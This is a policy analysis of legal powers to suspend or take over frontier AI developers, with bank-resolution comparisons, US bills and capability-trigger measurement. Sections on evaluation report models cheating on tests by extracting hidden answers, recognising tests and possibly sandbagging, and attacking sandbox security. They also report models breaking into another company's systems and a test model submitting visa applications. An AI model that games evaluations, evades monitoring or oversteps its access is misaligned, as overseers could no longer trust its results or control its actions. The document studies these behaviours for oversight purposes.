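Credit Suisse had an emergency plan, and the authorities' preferred strategy for resolving the bank was a "bail-in", which would have covered its losses by writing off some bonds or converting them into shares, then kept the bank operating in a restructured form. On March 19, 2023, the authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* puts the state's support at a 9 billion franc guarantee against losses and up to 100 billion francs in emergency liquidity.

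As part of the rescue, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off 16.5 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count toward a bank's capital and absorb losses in a crisis. The government had amended an emergency ordinance that day to authorize the write-off. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares.

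About 3,000 bondholders went to court. On October 1, 2025, in the first of about 360 cases, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked the write-off order, according to its press release *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). The bonds' terms allowed a write-off if a defined "viability event" occurred, but the court found that none had. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements (its common equity ratio at the end of 2022 was about 14 percent), and the state's measures had served to supply liquidity. The court also found that no law provided a sufficient basis for the order. It held that the new emergency provision was unconstitutional, partly because it violated the guarantee of property. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court rejected FINMA's argument that the order was a political act of state security that courts could not review.

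FINMA (2025) defended the write-off as part of a package to stabilize the bank and announced an appeal. UBS also appealed. The Federal Supreme Court has suspended the effect of the ruling, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, so the bonds remain worthless for now. The lower court has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off, and the appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

The state has done better in other cases. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a Supreme Court decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland* (Bluewin) reports that in July 2026 a US appeals court also rejected a claim by bondholders for about $370 million because Switzerland has sovereign immunity. The write-off may yet survive,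 but its legality is still unsettled after more than three years.

FINMA concluded that an emergency plan alone could not guarantee that a bank's essential functions would continue. According to AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026), it now wants a secure legal basis for several options, including an ordered sale of the whole bank or a breakup through partial sales. Even a detailed plan may not suit the crisis that occurs. Hirt (2026), in *Finanzmarktaufsicht*, reports that FINMA considers UBS's preferred strategy workable, though even this strategy depends on extensive emergency liquidity from the state.

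### Could a market price pull the trigger?

If official capital ratios react too slowly, share prices might be a better trigger, because investors react within minutes. The economist Mark Flannery proposed bonds that would turn into shares when a bank's share price fell far enough, giving the bank more capital without a decision by a regulator. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) identifies a flaw in using share prices this way, which is that the price determines whether the bond converts but also depends on whether investors expect it to convert.

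Take a bank with 10 million shares and a convertible bond of $20 million. After it has paid everyone else, $80 million is left for the shareholders and bondholders. The bond converts into 10 million new shares if the share price falls to $5 or less. (This is a simplified example with invented figures.)

If investors expect no conversion, the shareholders will have 80 − 20 = $60 million, or $6 a share, which is above the trigger, so the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, 20 million shares will divide the $80 million, at $4 each, which is below the trigger, so the bond converts. Either expectation proves right, although the bank's assets are the same either way. A rumor, or a trader who benefits from conversion, could determine which outcome occurs.

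With other terms, no share price is consistent with the conversion rule. Suppose the bond converts into only 1 million shares and $60 million is left. If the bond doesn't convert, each share is worth (60 − 20) ÷ 10 = $4, so it should convert. If it does convert, each share is worth 60 ÷ 11, or about $5.45, so it should not have converted.

The problem disappears if bondholders get shares worth exactly what they are owed at the trigger price, which here means 4 million shares at $5 each. But conversion then costs the shareholders nothing, so they have no reason to run the bank more carefully to avoid it.

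Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri later showed, in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure* (2016), that continuous trading largely removes the multiple prices, because the share price adjusts as it approaches the trigger. This holds only if conversion hurts shareholders, which a high enough trigger ensures. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, describes a broader difficulty. If investors expect a regulator to rescue a weak bank, its share price already reflects the rescue and reveals less about how weak the bank is. The regulator therefore needs good information of its own. In practice, the trigger for AT1 bonds is generally a capital ratio or a regulator's decision.

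A frontier developer's share price would be a risky trigger for much the same reason. If investors expected to lose money in a takeover, their fear would lower the price and make a takeover more likely. A capability test avoids this loop because a model's score does not depend on what investors expect.

### What carries over to AI

Banks, investors and regulators all calculate capital by the same published rules. No such rules exist for dangerous AI capabilities, and experts disagree about what to test and how to interpret the results. An agreed measure would not be enough on its own, because Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both had healthy capital ratios shortly before they collapsed. The FDIC's grounds for takeover also include concealing records, refusing an inspection and defying an order. These may be more useful as a model, since they are as easy to recognize at an AI developer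 as at a bank and don't require a capability test.

The 90-day rule also has a feature worth copying, but with a much shorter deadline. Once a bank reaches the bottom category, officials who want to wait must give their reasons in writing, and their permission to wait expires. A similar rule would suit a developer that had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, because an official would have to sign off on any decision not to act.

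Insolvency makes a bank takeover easier to justify. The owners have already lost most of their investment, so they can claim little if their losses are measured against what they would have received in liquidation. A developer that crosses a capability threshold may be worth more than ever, and its owners would measure their losses against business as usual. State control of a developer would also be harder to end, because the FDIC can sell a bank, but selling a dangerous model to a competitor would not remove the danger.

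The bank model fits much better if a developer runs out of money, the case Schneier and Sanders have in mind. A bridge company could keep serving customers while the government looked for a suitable buyer. Without a bridge company, a bankruptcy court might treat the weights as an asset to sell for the best price.

The FDIC also has permanent staff who close banks, a fund to pay for closures, and experience from hundreds of mostly small failures. An AI authority would start with none of this, and there are so few frontier developers that its first takeover might be its biggest. Living wills would be an inexpensive way to prepare. Officials would learn how each developer works by reviewing its plan and returning it for revision. The 2016 reviews of banks' living wills suggest that most early plans would have to be returned.

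They should be more careful about borrowing the banks' rules on pay. In the Credit Suisse rescue, the Swiss finance ministry canceled the executive board's bonuses and cut those of the next two levels of management by 50 and 25 percent, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2026, as Bloomberg reports. Such cuts are reasonable when managers have helped ruin a bank, but at a developer where the state steps in because the model is so capable, they would drive away people the state needs.

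A deposit run and a theft of model weights can both happen within hours. A government can stop a run by guaranteeing the deposits, because depositors who believe they will be paid have no reason to withdraw. No guarantee can recover stolen weights, and a theft can happen before the weekend, when authorities usually take over failing banks. Security rules and on-site inspectors therefore have to protect the weights well before any takeover.

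The stay on contract termination would be easier to apply to AI developers. A similar law would prevent a cloud provider from cutting off a developer's computing power simply because the state had stepped in, but researchers could still resign the same day.

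## Which powers over AI developers exist, and which are proposed?

US officials have no law for taking control of frontier AI developers like the one the FDIC uses to take over banks. To take control of a developer today, they would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for weapons factories, wartime shortages and exports. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would create powers designed for AI, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

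### Existing US powers

The Defense Production Act works mainly through purchasing. Section 101 lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before others if he considers this necessary for national defense. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion about computing power is based on this wording. Another section lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

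A company that receives a priority order keeps its managers and gets paid for what it supplies. An agency could use the Act to get ahead of other customers or, more doubtfully, to demand a model on terms the developer had refused, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic. The agency could not use the Act to run the company. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

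Most of the Act's powers, including those in section 101, are also temporary. In its 2018 renewal, Congress set them to expire on September 30, 2025, so any later use, including in a step-in plan, depends on a further extension.

Export controls are quicker to use. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for a particular export even if the published rules don't. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling its best AI chips to China. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so these controls can affect a developer's own staff. In June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a Commerce Department letter barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone.

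Companies have little recourse against export control decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. But export controls only govern who receives a technology, so they give officials no authority to manage the developer.

The existing power closest to a step-in is 50 U.S.C. 3816, a 1948 provision of the military draft law. It lets the president order goods from any company able to make them, if Congress has authorized those goods exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, the president can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency run it to produce the goods. The government must pay fair compensation for the goods and rent for the facility.

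US law therefore already has a version of the fifth rung of the escalation ladder, temporary operation by the state, but it suits an artillery-shell factory much better than an AI developer. The government can use the power only when a military order goes unfilled, so it can't take over a developer that supplies the Pentagon on time, however dangerous its models are. The statute covers orders for "articles or materials", which may not include access to a model, since that looks more like a service. The section also sets no time limit and no procedure for handing the facility back.

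A White House executive order on June 2, 2026, added a voluntary arrangement that developers can legally decline. FedScoop reports that the order asks developers for early access to their models. TensorFeed, a little-known news site, reports that federal officials get up to 30 days to examine a submitted model before its release, mainly for cyber and other security risks. It also reports that the White House pulled an earlier version, with a 90-day review, hours before its planned signing on May 28.

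### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. No statute authorized the seizure. Little changed inside the mills, because the companies' presidents stayed on as managers under government orders. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He gave the mills back, and the strike went ahead.

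Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Some laws did allow the government to seize plants, including the one now at 50 U.S.C. 3816, but Truman had not met their conditions. The government's lawyers called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Congress had also considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and rejected it.

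Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Congress has said almost nothing about taking over AI developers, so the president's power to carry out an improvised seizure today would be uncertain at best. The legal case for a seizure would be weaker if Congress passed a law that allowed officials only to suspend a model, because a court could then infer that Congress had decided against takeovers.

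The ruling does not prevent Congress from creating a step-in right. It is a strong reason to create one before a crisis, since a president who takes over a company without authorization from Congress may have to return it within weeks, as Truman did.

### Europe and China

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market. The Commission can evaluate the model first. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026.

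For a model that runs on the developer's servers, withdrawal means ending the service in the EU. Recall has very little effect once a developer has published the weights. The Act doesn't let the Commission run a developer, and an American company could leave the European market and keep training in the United States.

China's government has formal powers as well as the informal ones that the Cairo Review describes. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules. State investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is closer to a step-in right than anything in the EU's AI Act. It lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, and requires the state to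 return what is still usable and pay for losses.

### The main US proposals

Two House bills introduced in July 2026 would let officials stop a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Anthropic (2026) published its recommendations, the Advanced AI Framework, in June and by October was circulating a draft bill based on them, the AEGIS Act. An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, comes from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

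| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What it allows | Court review | Time limit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already happened | Homeland security secretary | Any proportionate step, up to shutting a model down | Appeals court, after the order | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use | District court, after a final order | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
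| Anthropic's framework | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or one that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Fines, a ban on new releases, limits on released models | Fast-track review, or a court's approval first | Only for provisional measures | None |
| AEGIS draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Blocking a model's release or use | Before the order | None reported | None reported |
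| S. 2938 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy secretary | Compulsory testing, and no release without it | No special procedure | Program ends after seven years | None |

**The AI Kill Switch Act.** The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to cut off users or shut down a model. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The homeland security secretary could order such a company to act after a "covered incident". Such an incident occurs when, outside testing, a model resists a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal nobody gave it, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

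The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower. It requires the secretary to determine that an incident has occurred, so a test showing that a model could design a pathogen would not be enough. It also appears to exclude models that a developer keeps entirely to itself, because it covers models that a company makes available to others.

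A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Meanwhile the order would stay in force, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying it. The company would have to preserve the weights and tell users how the order affected them. The order would never expire, a serious gap if an administration loses interest in the case but does not want to take responsibility for lifting it.

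The **FRONTIER Act** would let the commerce secretary act before any harm occurred. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

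The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, a risk that exists now would qualify even if the disaster itself could be years away. A model that can already give a terrorist significant help might therefore meet the definition on the day it finishes training. That would make the clause close to a capability threshold, though a court might read "imminent" more strictly.

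The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that would lapse 45 days after Commerce served it. The developer would have 10 days from service to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If both took all the time allowed, Commerce would have five days left to make a written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

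No court could review the provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge examined the government's reasons. The judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying it would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

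The bill handles step-out well. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and, where possible, how the developer can fix the problem. An order can also allow the model's use if certain safeguards are in place. Commerce has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.

The FRONTIER Act would do less than banking law to make officials act. Once a bank's capital falls to 2 percent, its regulator must justify any delay in acting. The bill would require the commerce secretary to justify taking action but not to explain ignoring a warning. Licensed evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary would only have to consider issuing an order.

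Anthropic's framework offers several options. Under the most cautious one, an agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. It could go to court only over specific failures, such as an evaluation that the developer never completed, or over a risk that the developer's assessment or an independent evaluator had found. This would protect developers from officials with a grudge, but it would also prevent the state from acting on a danger that the developer and every evaluator had missed.

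The AEGIS draft is private, and public accounts of it rely largely on a report by Politico. The framework lists four risks: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only for the first three. Automated research would presumably not justify a block until it led to one of them. Neither list includes chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

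Only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval first is a safeguard, and judges can issue urgent orders within hours, but it is less clear whether they could assess a classified technical finding that quickly. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, is one of the companies it would regulate.

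### Closing off other routes

Both the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft would stop officials from choosing whichever law suits them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under the draft Commerce would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would have to go to a judge to do so. Commerce sent the June letter to Anthropic, so a ban on other agencies would not have prevented it, though the requirement to go to court might have.

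The FRONTIER Act's version also names the president. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to limit a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to the procedure. A developer could sue over any order that broke this rule, and the order would be unenforceable.

The restriction depends on the government's reasons, so officials could try to get around it by saying that they were keeping technology from foreign nationals or enforcing a military contract. If they argued that the risk of catastrophe had played no substantial part in their decision, a court would have to determine their real motive.

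Developers benefit a great deal from a single procedure, since they know which official to deal with and which court to go to. But the government lacks any power that the procedure leaves out. Suppose inspectors find that a developer stores the weights of a dangerous model on poorly protected servers. The FRONTIER Act mentions storage when it defines catastrophic risk, but the commerce secretary can restrict only development, release and internal use. The secretary could forbid the developer to use the model until it improved its security. That would pressure the company, but the weights would stay on the same servers in the meantime.

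### Does any proposal let the state run a developer?

None of these five proposals would put the government in charge of a developer's operations, even temporarily. Their strongest power, suspending a model, is on the third rung of the ladder, and the tests and evaluators are on the first two. They don't provide for public managers, government custody of the weights in an emergency, or continued service to customers under state control. However, the AI Kill Switch Act would direct officials to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

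The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, is the only one of the five to mention nationalization, and only as a subject for research. Section 5(b)(8) would require the Energy Department to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The department would report to Congress, which would have to pass another law before anyone could take over a company. The bill doesn't specify who decides when superintelligence seems likely, or on what evidence. A study hardly needs those details, but the phrase couldn't work as a trigger for a takeover without them.

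Its testing program would be more intrusive than the nationalization clause. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department needed for testing, which could include training data, code and model weights. Those that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore hold a copy of a frontier model without nationalizing anything, and would have to protect that copy from spies.

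On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary of the bill covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans, such as by overthrowing the US government. S. 2938 has a much narrower definition, which requires a system to work independently for long periods, match people across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

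A ban is attractive because the state would not need to run a model that nobody may build. But a developer might build one by accident, and somebody would then have to secure the weights, decide whether to delete them and find out how it happened. A temporary step-in would be more useful at that point than a fine.

Congress could add such a power to any of these bills. If it passed the FRONTIER Act first, a later step-in law would have to refer expressly to the Act's emergency procedure. Otherwise a developer could argue that the procedure ruled out a takeover on the same ground.

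### The position in December 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a House vote on a combined AI bill in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By then, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

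Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expected that the old Congress might restrict exports of AI chips during its lame-duck session, between the election and the arrival of new members in January. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to put such restrictions into the annual defense bill. These would limit what Nvidia can sell to China but give the government no new control over AI developers. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

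The new Democratic majorities may not be enough to pass new AI rules. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans may support new rules, but that Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry and encouraged it to police itself.

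Trump's own effort is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group is setting up a system for labs to report hacks and other incidents, and that its leaders warned companies not to report them late. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

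At its first meeting, the group agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules. The report, which was still pending in December, will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include when the state should take control of a model, but the administration favors self-policing and may well focus on what companies should do themselves.

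## How could a capability trigger be defined and measured?

Someone has to establish that a model is dangerous before officials can suspend it or take over its developer. Laws, bills and company policies rely on five kinds of evidence.

| Trigger | Example of the quantity | Who measures it | How early it warns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Before training starts | Some small models are very capable |
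| Test results | Can break into many well-defended systems without human help | The developer or an outside evaluator | During or after training, usually before release | Disputed scoring, leaked answers, models that recognize the test |
| Incident | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The developer reports it and an official confirms it | After harm or a near miss | Comes late, and may leave out tests and unreleased models |
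| Automation of AI research | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The developer, from its own records | Before the stronger models that the research produces | No agreed measure, and the evidence stays inside the company |
| Official's finding | No number, only a written judgment that catastrophe is imminent | A minister or agency | As soon as the official has enough information | Delay, weak evidence or political motives |

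### Counting computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. US proposals usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but below the US one.

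Compute is a useful trigger because developers know roughly how much they will need before training starts. Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when a thief could already steal it.

Compute is a much less reliable measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research has found that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type work through a question before answering, and they do better when given more time. A developer can therefore improve a model's results after training without adding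 to its count of training operations.

It is also debatable which compute should count toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the compute that produces artificial training data, or the compute a developer loses when a run fails and has to restart. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. A harder case is a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model with less compute than the threshold.

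Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending on AI research or compute as the trigger instead. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Spending is a poor trigger for a takeover because it cannot show when a company's model becomes dangerous, but it is a sensible way to choose which companies must file reports or admit inspectors.

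### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Regulators in some industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI regulators could do the same. Regulators would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could lead to harm, and then identify the capability at which the risk becomes too high.

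Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a deadly biological attack. It estimates that 20 groups a year will attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that raised each group's chance to 1 in 10,000 would add about 0.18 points, which is over the limit. The capability threshold would be the amount of help that raises each group's chance to 6 in 100,000. But if only five groups made the attempt, the same model would add 0.045 points, which is within the limit.

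AI regulators have no accident record to estimate risk from, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger. Risk estimates would help set those thresholds but would not decide a case alone.

Nine of the twelve company safety policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already contain capability thresholds. (METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models.) Most describe a threshold in words, such as giving significant help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, so someone has to decide which test results amount to significant help.

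### How the scoring rule can decide the outcome

Numerical measures still require judgment. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

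METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. A trigger set at 40 hours would fire under the last two methods but not under the standard one.

A law would also have to specify how certain the result must be. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours under the standard method, and from 13 to 11,400 hours excluding the cheating attempts. If the law required the bottom of the interval to exceed 40 hours, neither result would set off the trigger.

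METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. An official bound by a mandatory 40-hour trigger might have had to act on a number that METR didn't trust.

The best scoring rule depends on which danger the trigger is meant to detect. A model that steals an answer may be showing some skill at hacking, even though this doesn't show that it can finish a long software project. A cyber trigger could therefore reasonably count such attempts, which METR's standard method marks as failures. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. If so, the law would need to specify the instructions as well as the scoring.

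OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator whose result could trigger a state takeover would need the right to report that result directly to the government.

### False alarms and missed dangers

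Even a good test's alarms will often be false if few models are dangerous. Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, it flags an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones, so about half of its alarms are false.

A second test with the same error rates can help, depending on how officials combine the results.

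| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| Both tests are positive | 4.05 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 6% |
| At least one of two is positive | 4.95 | 0.05 | 9.26 | 65% |

Requiring two positive results nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the number of dangerous models that go undetected. That may be worthwhile before the state takes over a company, because a mistake could ruin it, but it isn't worthwhile when the alarm leads only to more testing, because a false alarm then does little harm.

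These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. Two tests may both give wrong results because their questions have leaked into the training data, or because the model recognizes both as tests. In the worst case, the second test has the same errors as the first, and half the alarms are still false.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common dangerous models are. If half of all frontier models were dangerous, only about 5 percent of the single test's alarms would be false. Nobody knows what share of frontier models are dangerous, and developers train too few of them for regulators to learn a test's error rates from experience.

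### OpenAI's threshold in practice

The best-documented use of a capability threshold is OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release for models at its High capability level, and also during development for models at its Critical level.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

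On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring Astra for risky actions when it worked as an agent.

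OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, but mainly because its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

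This is strong evidence of hacking skill, but the definition leaves room for judgment. OpenAI gave no number for "many" systems, so an outsider could not tell how close the decision was.

OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the Critical rating because it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough. It planned to give advanced cyber access only to a small group of testers at first. In tests designed to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and OpenAI had other safeguards in case the model did not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

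Under OpenAI's approach, doubt was enough to trigger better security 25 days before the final decision, a feature that would be useful in a step-in law. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough, while it had a product to sell. At a minimum, a government would need someone other than the developer to judge the safeguards.

### Models that recognize a test

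A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. It could follow rules it would otherwise break, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. METR saw substantial signs that Sol understood its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

OpenAI gave the models Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks that they could shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the improvement may well be real. But a model that recognized the shortcut as a test and avoided it would also have scored zero.

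In June, before these results, METR warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary tests before release cannot determine whether this has happened. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

That is an argument for resident inspectors, who could read records of how a model behaves during everyday work inside the company. They could also check whether the developer penalizes a model for the reasoning it writes down as it works. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this, because a model penalized this way may learn to hide its intentions.

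### When AI automates AI research

A model that speeds up AI research may be dangerous before it can carry out an attack, because it could help produce much stronger models faster than officials can test them. OpenAI's framework treats fully automated AI research as Critical. One measure is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

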